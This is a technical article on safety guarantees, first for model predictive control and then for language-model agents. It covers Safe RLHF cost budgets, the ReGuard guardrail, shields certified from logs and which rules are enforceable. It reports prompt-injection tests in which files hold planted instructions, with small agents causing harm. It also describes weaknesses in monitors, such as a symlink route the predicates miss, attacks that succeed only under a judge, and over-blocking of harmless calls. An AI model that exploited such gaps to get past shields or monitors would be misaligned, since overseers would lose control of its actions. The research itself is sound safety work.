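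A network that imitates MPC saves time. Engineers solve many planning problems beforehand and train the network to reproduce the answers. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested two trained networks against an optimal policy over 500 runs. Both were much faster, but only one performed nearly as well. The other performed poorly and often violated the constraints.

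*Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* adds a quadratic program after the network to enforce limits on a jointed robot's torque and acceleration. This controller reached its target in all 100 scenarios, and its cost averaged 4.7% above that of a full solver, which was more than 1,000 times slower. Without the quadratic program, the network succeeded in only 73 scenarios and broke the torque limit by up to 46 newton-metres. A common shortcut for model predictive control that performs only one round of optimisation per action took about 2.4 milliseconds and failed in 12 scenarios.

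The quadratic program is therefore well worth its small computing time. But it enforces only limits that apply at each instant, so an action it permits may still be unsafe.

Engineers can also divide the task between a learned policy and a planner that solves for each action. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), a learned policy adapts the car's speed and MPC handles the detailed driving. The MPC planner can reject a speed that doesn't fit its constraints, much like a predictive safety filter. Each decision takes 38 of the 100 milliseconds available, and the learned policy adds less than 1% to the time.

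### Policies that are still in training

An MPC plan meets the constraints of its planning problem whenever the solver succeeds, but a policy network may break them, especially early in training. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish between *initial feasibility*, where a policy meets the planning constraints from the present state, and *endless feasibility*, where it will also meet them at every later step.

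They tested the distinction on their braking car. When MPC without a terminal set looked only a few steps ahead, it again accepted hopeless states and braked too late. With ten steps, both problems almost disappeared. A policy trained with the same ten-step check still failed from many states after 10 rounds of training, but after 10,000 rounds it was safe from nearly as many states as MPC.

How well an early check predicts later failures depends on the type of constraint. When the constraint only required the next state to be in the maximal safe set, partly trained policies passed the check in many states from which they later failed. When a CBF condition also limited how fast the car approached the boundary, a policy that passed the first check nearly always continued to pass. Engineers who want to use a policy before training is complete should therefore test whole runs or add a safety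 filter.

Yang and colleagues' training method improves the reward only in states from which the current policy is already safe. In all other states, it reduces the predicted violation. In theory, this makes the set of safe starting states grow throughout training.

### When no admissible action arrives in time

A controller can end up without an action because no solution exists or because the solver hasn't found one yet. Slack variables address the first problem by allowing constraint violations that are penalized, but they don't make a slow solver finish on time. The controller in *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* needed slack in only 0.7% of steps, while the heat-pump controller needed it whenever a run started outside the temperature range.

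With a learned safety filter, errors in the network can make it look as if no safe action exists. He's remedy is to relax the filter's condition and tighten the original limits to compensate. Suppose the learned function is never off by more than ε, and some action can always reduce a violation to at most a fraction β of its size in one step. The filter may then accept actions that miss its condition by up to

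ε · (1 + β) / (1 − β)

if the designer tightens the state limits by 2βε/(1 − β). With β = 0.5, the filter's tolerance is 3ε and the limits tighten by 2ε. With β = 0.9, the figures are 19ε and 18ε. The filter then always has an action available, and the system stays within its original limits.

The method can't use the car's maximal safe set, because a car that leaves this set can't return to it. The method needs a smaller set, such as the states from which braking at 3 m/s² is enough. It also requires establishing ε for every state and action, which is as hard as verifying any other learned safe set.

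If the solver is late, the controller can continue with the previous plan, because the recursive-feasibility proof shows that the rest of that plan still meets every limit and ends in the terminal set. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with a plan to brake at 3 m/s² for one second and 5 m/s² for the next. If the solver then fails completely, the car can finish the plan and keep braking fully until it stops, 2.6 metres from the wall. The delay doesn't add to the stopping distance because the car keeps braking while it waits.

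This works only while the old plan's predictions hold. Without corrections, small errors in braking add up, so the terminal set needs a margin for the longest interruption engineers expect.

A solver may also have a usable answer before it finishes. Liebeskind and colleagues stopped each calculation after two seconds and used the best plan found by then. The controller solved the problem up to three times per action, so the slowest decision took 6.3 seconds. For a faster system, it is safer to prepare a fallback action first and have a separate timer send it if the solver misses the deadline. The fallback can be the next action in the previous plan, or a simple policy such as full braking, as long as the system is still in a state where that policy works.

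A system can still be safe when no solution exists. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, a simulated vehicle sometimes started in states where a cautious CBF condition had no solution, yet it still avoided the obstacle, so an emergency stop would have been unnecessary. In other systems, stopping is difficult. A drone that switches off its motors falls, a tokamak needs careful control while it shuts down, and a software agent that blocks every payment can leave wages unpaid. Engineers therefore have to design and test how a system stops as they would any other fallback policy.

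## Do the guarantees carry over to language-model agents?

Full braking is a reliable fallback for the car because its designer can use the distance, the speed and the strength of the brakes to prove that it works. Such proofs are harder for an agent built on a large language model, for four reasons. Its state is a transcript of every instruction, reply and tool result so far, so it almost never visits the same state twice. Its actions are passages of text or calls to software tools. There is often no natural measure of how close it is to failure, like the car's distance to a wall. And operators may replace the underlying model every few months, so a guarantee about one model soon goes out of date.

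Researchers have nonetheless adapted expected-cost budgets, safety value functions and shields to these agents.

### A budget for harmful answers

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned this into a constrained Markov decision process. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a second network, the *cost model*, learned to give harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

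E[ C(y, x) ] + d ≤ 0

where C is the cost of answer y to prompt x, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Over three rounds of training with a Lagrange multiplier, harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. None of the seven fixed penalty weights they tried balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

Because costs can be negative, very harmless answers can make up for harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which meets the limit for any d up to 0.8. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare whole cost distributions. Their aim is for the new model to have lower costs than the original at every level, from its best answers to its worst. But the constraint they use in training adds up only the improvements:

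∫ max(0, Q_old(u) − Q_new(u)) du ≥ κ, from u = 0 to u = 1

where Q(u) is the cost that a share u of answers do not exceed, and κ is the required improvement. A model that improves nine answers out of ten can satisfy this even if its worst answers become more harmful. Giving the worst answers more weight reduces the problem. In tests, the method produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful.

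An earlier method adds a statistical test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back m prompts from training and accept the trained model only if

mean cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the mean cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is zero, a model passes with 4,000 test prompts and fails with 400. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and each new model needs a new test. It also limits harm only as the cost model measures it.

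Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, showed that errors in that measurement can make a budget impossible to meet. The multiplier settles when the *measured* rate of harm or refusal equals the budget ε. If the scoring model overstates the true rate by b, training pushes the true rate toward ε − b. In Han's experiment, the budget for refusing harmless requests was 10%, but the scoring model overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the target was −6%. Since no model can reach a negative rate, the multiplier kept rising, and the growing pressure against refusing undermined the limit on harmful answers. After Han corrected the scores with labelled examples, 4.8% of answers to about 1,000 adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.6% without the correction and 8.9% without a budget. Han also had to change how training combines rewards and penalties, because Girgis and de Schaetzen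 (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, had found that a widely used training method rescales them in a way that distorts the effect of the multipliers.

Safe RLHF covers only single questions and answers. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to continuing interactions and proves convergence. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires every policy tried during training to meet the limits. For agents that use tools, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) notes that labels for the correct action at each step are usually unavailable, so its method has another language model judge the whole run.

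Constrained training can work poorly for language-model agents. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary weighted reward missed 83.6% of the referrals it should have made. Constrained training reduced this only to 82.1%.

### When refusing is not safe

A guardrail checks a language model's output and usually blocks anything it classifies as harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that blocking an action also has consequences. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and its guardrail blocks the next command, the car hits the obstacle. The paper argues that a guardrail should instead work like a safety filter, with a monitor that predicts failures and a fallback policy that takes over in time to prevent them. It defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an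 overspent budget, rather than by the agent's wording.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with 1 billion parameters that takes a description of the situation as input. A language model normally scores each possible next word by how likely it is. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model with the discounted safety Bellman equation so that the score instead estimates the worst safety margin that will follow. The same scores provide both the monitor and the fallback policy. If the agent's proposed action has a negative score, ReGuard replaces it with the highest-scoring action. ReGuard needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so it can monitor and correct agents built on different models.

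In the main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. It has to pass two round obstacles and reach the far end of the road. Each system in the table chose every action itself. The first system had direct access to the car's position and heading, while the others worked from text.

| System | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with full access to the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
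| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, not trained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, not trained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the system with full access, so the text contained most of the information it needed. The untrained models in the comparison, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025), are out of date, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so 39.5% is a poor guide to how well current models would drive.

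Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard, without retraining, to supervise three other language models, and it achieved the highest success rate with each. They compared it with a monitor based on LlamaGuard, an existing classifier. The monitor stopped the simulation when it predicted a collision. This prevented many crashes, but the car reached the end no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a good steering policy hardly helped, because the monitor predicted only the next step and often warned too late to avoid a crash. A check that looks only one second ahead has the same problem in the braking car example.

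The paper concludes that engineers should train the monitor and the fallback policy together. The experiment clearly shows that the monitor has to look more than one step ahead. But it didn't include a far-sighted monitor trained separately from the fallback policy, so the added benefit of training them together is less clear.

ReGuard's monitor also has a serious weakness, because it classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback policy failed. It was much better at judging whether the best possible policy could still avoid failure, but a safety filter needs its own fallback policy to work. With an accurate simulator, engineers could catch these errors by simulating the fallback policy before allowing each action, as in the Simplex architecture.

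In another test, a shopping agent had to bring the total of a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. For example, if a cart contains five $20 items and four $12 items, removing the five expensive ones leaves $48. If the agent removes a $12 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $56, so that first removal is permitted but not safe. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference. Training took 150 hours on one graphics processor, although the safe set in this test has a simple formula. A cart is safe if using the remaining removals on the most expensive items brings the total below $50.

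A guardrail has less control when it can only advise a person. Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard give spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by a language model, and supplied ReGuard with the correct steering action. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a simulated driver that responded only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and its training depends on a simulator that reliably detects whether a run ended in failure. Engineers can build such a simulator for a car on a short road, but building one for an agent that negotiates contracts is much harder, because the outcome depends on how other people react and may not be clear for months.

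### One certificate for every model

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses ordinary logs of an agent's actions to calculate a limit on its risk. The limit applies to any model, so operators can replace the model without recalculating it.

One approach reduces the agent's transcript to a few *predicates*, yes-or-no facts such as whether the agent has permission to change files. Five predicates give at most 32 states, however long the transcript becomes. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. A shield lists the actions allowed in each state and always includes HALT. An action is admissible if it is on the list. It may carry some risk, as long as the risk for the whole task stays within a budget.

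The method makes four assumptions:

- Once the predicates and the action are known, the rest of the transcript doesn't affect what happens next.
- A harmful state is permanent.
- HALT is always safe unless harm has already happened.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.

The logs show how often each action led from one state to another. For each state and action, Baheri and Wei consider every set of outcome probabilities that differs from the recorded frequencies by no more than

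β = √[ (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) ]

where the difference is the sum of the absolute differences for all outcomes. Here n is the number of observations used, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state–action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the acceptable chance that the logs are misleading. For example, suppose there are 100 such pairs with two possible outcomes each, and δ is 5%. If a call did harm in 1% of 4,000 observations, its true rate could be as high as about 4.2%. With 400 observations, it could be about 11%. If an action has too few observations, the method assumes that any outcome on the engineer's list could be certain to follow.

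The worst-case risk then comes from a version of Bellman's equation:

V̄ₖ(s) = max over a in D(s) and q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · V̄ₖ₋₁(s′)

D(s) is the shield's list for state s, C(s, a) is the set of probabilities compatible with the logs, and k is now the number of calls left. V̄ is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after a safe stop. With no calls left, it is also 0 in every other harmless state. The main theorem is

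P( V_π(s₀) ≤ V̄_T(s₀) for every policy π that obeys the shield ) ≥ 1 − δ

where V_π(s₀) is the true probability that policy π causes harm within T calls from the starting state s₀. With δ = 5%, operators can be 95% confident that no model behind the shield exceeds the calculated risk. In the terms used for other systems, this is a chance constraint on the whole run. It applies to every model because the equation always assumes the most dangerous choice that the shield allows.

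A computer builds the shield by first allowing every action, then removing actions until V̄_T(s₀) is within the budget. Where possible, it keeps the actions that the task needs. At worst, it leaves only HALT, which is safe but makes no progress on the task.

On a small grid where Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, the calculated limit on one shield's risk was 7.2%, while its true worst-case risk was 0.9%. The calculated limit held for all 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes. Because the method is this cautious, the shield blocked half of the possible moves. It would have blocked only a quarter if the method could have used every observation, but the statistics are valid only if engineers fix the number of observations before they look at the logs and discard any extra ones.

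### Why trusting the estimates failed

In Baheri and Wei's second test, an agent in a simulated file system had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to production files. Certain sequences of calls caused harm, such as gaining write access to those files before confirmation and then changing them. The 4,000 logged runs came from a competent agent that never followed a harmful sequence.

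A comparison shield treated the frequencies in these logs as exact. It gave the harmful outcomes a probability of zero because they had never occurred in the logs, so missing data on untried actions counted as evidence of safety. The shield therefore certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and a policy designed to cause harm succeeded every time.

The shield based on confidence sets assumed the worst about untried actions and forbade 4.2% of the state–action pairs. With this shield, the same harmful policy never succeeded. A simpler shield, which blocked every action with fewer than ten observations, was also safe but forbade 80.2% of the pairs.

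They then placed seven controllers behind the shield: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two randomness settings each. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained planted instructions meant to make the agent cause harm. None of the 1,050 runs ended in harm. The table shows the scripted agent and the three language models at their less random setting.

| Controller | Harmful runs without shield | Harmful runs with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
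|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the shield because it tended to request write access too early. When the shield blocked the call and prompted it for another action, the model often went back to get confirmation. Requesting access does no harm by itself, so the shield had to account for later steps, which Fernandez's check at the moment of action does not do. The shield couldn't make up for a lack of skill, and the smallest model never completed the task.

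With 150 runs per controller, the results are consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 2% for any one controller and an average rate of up to about 0.3% across all seven. But the calculated risk was already zero to two decimal places, so the runs mainly tested whether the assumptions held. Baheri and Wei built the file system themselves, and it was more orderly than real ones. They also defined harm using the same predicates that the shield uses.

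### What the logs cannot show

The certificate covers any model, but only if the predicates capture everything that matters. Baheri and Wei check this by testing whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state and action are known. With all the predicates in place, none of the 15 state–action pairs they could test showed this dependence. When they deleted the predicate for confirmation, four of seven pairs did. The test can therefore detect a missing predicate from the logs, but it cannot prove that none is missing, because it covers only situations that occurred and detects only some kinds of dependence on the past.

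Suppose a folder outside the protected directory contains a link to a production file. An agent that changes the file through this link damages production, but the predicates still classify it as working outside the protected directory. If no logged run used the link, the problem won't appear in the logs. Even if a run did use it, the logs might not record any harm, because the software uses the same predicates to identify harm. A more capable model might be more likely to find such a route.

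Small gaps in the predicates can add substantial risk. If the hidden history can change the outcome probabilities by at most η, measured in the same way as β, the calculated risk rises by at most Tη/2. For a task with ten calls, an η of 0.02 can add 10 percentage points, which is twice the 5% risk budget in the file-system test. An η this small could not be measured from that test's logs, because chance alone could produce an apparent difference of about 0.20 even with no dependence on the past.

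The fourth assumption is plausible for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whichever model gives the command, but less so for people. If a manager more readily approves requests written by a more persuasive model, replacing the model changes the outcome probabilities, and the old certificate no longer applies even though the tools and the shield are the same. Operators also need a new certificate if they change the agent's permissions or the definition of harm.

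Pandya and colleagues reject the assumption that HALT is safe. That assumption suits tasks such as editing files, which a person can finish later, but not tasks such as running a firm's payroll. For payroll, engineers would have to replace HALT with a fallback policy that pays the wages, and show that it works from every state the shield allows.

### Writing down what counts as failure

Pandya and colleagues call specifying safety for AI systems an open area of research. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies which rules software can enforce exactly by checking each tool call, blocking every violation without blocking anything that follows the rule. These are the rules for which every violation occurs at a definite point in the record of actions and the software can detect that point from the information it has.

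| Harm | What the state has to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paying one recipient more than a daily limit | Total paid to that recipient today | Every payment must pass through the check |
| Sending messages after the user has withdrawn access | Whether access has been withdrawn | The change must reach the software in time |
| Changing production files without confirmation | Location, permissions and confirmation | The predicates may miss another route to the files |
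| Emailing personal data to an outsider | Approved recipients and whether the text contains personal data | Software may misjudge the text |
| Leaving wages unpaid on Friday | The date and which wages are unpaid | Blocking actions doesn't pay anyone |
| Never confirming a payment | No finite record is enough | Confirmation could always come later |
| Giving biased advice | Advice to many different users | People may disagree about what counts as bias |

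The first three harms are easy to describe as a set of states. Unpaid wages are too, but preventing them requires taking an action rather than blocking one. Ray's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that blocking an action has no outside effect. A rule that every payment must *eventually* be confirmed is never broken at any particular moment, because confirmation could still come later. Engineers can instead require confirmation before each payment, which software can enforce.

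Harms that depend on the meaning of a text are harder to guard against, because the software has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Ray tested 23 language models and classifiers as judges of 132 instructions, 35 of which were harmful. To guarantee that a judge would miss no more than 5% of harmful instructions, the method had to block every instruction, whichever judge it used. This was due more to the small amount of data than to the quality of the judges. The method set its threshold using only half of the harmful instructions at a time, which is fewer than the 19 that the standard formula needs to certify a 5% limit, even for a perfect judge. With a 10% limit, the method still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions when it used one of the better judges.

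Ray also ran an agent 949 times with a judge checking its tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of paired runs, five attacks succeeded only when the judge was active, because an agent that can't take one action may try another. Logs from an unsupervised agent therefore don't show how well a judge will work in use. Baheri and Wei's limit covers whatever the agent does next, including such changes in behaviour, but their method needs predicates that the software can evaluate reliably.

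More labelled examples make a judge's error rate easier to estimate, but somebody still has to decide what the labels mean. In Dai and colleagues' study, people checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, and their agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%. Kim and colleagues face the same problem when they use a chance constraint to keep harmful chatbot replies below 1%. They use a classifier to estimate whether a reply is harmful and check its reliability on labelled data, so the guarantee depends on what the labellers consider harmful.

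Engineers can sometimes avoid these judgements by enforcing a stricter rule that software can check. An agent that may email only approved recipients can't send personal data to anyone else by email, whatever the text contains. This is like using a smaller safe set for the car, which rules out some harmless actions in return for a simpler guarantee. For example, the agent couldn't email a restaurant to book a table until somebody had approved the address. It is hard to find a stricter rule against biased advice or misinformation that would still let the agent answer most questions.
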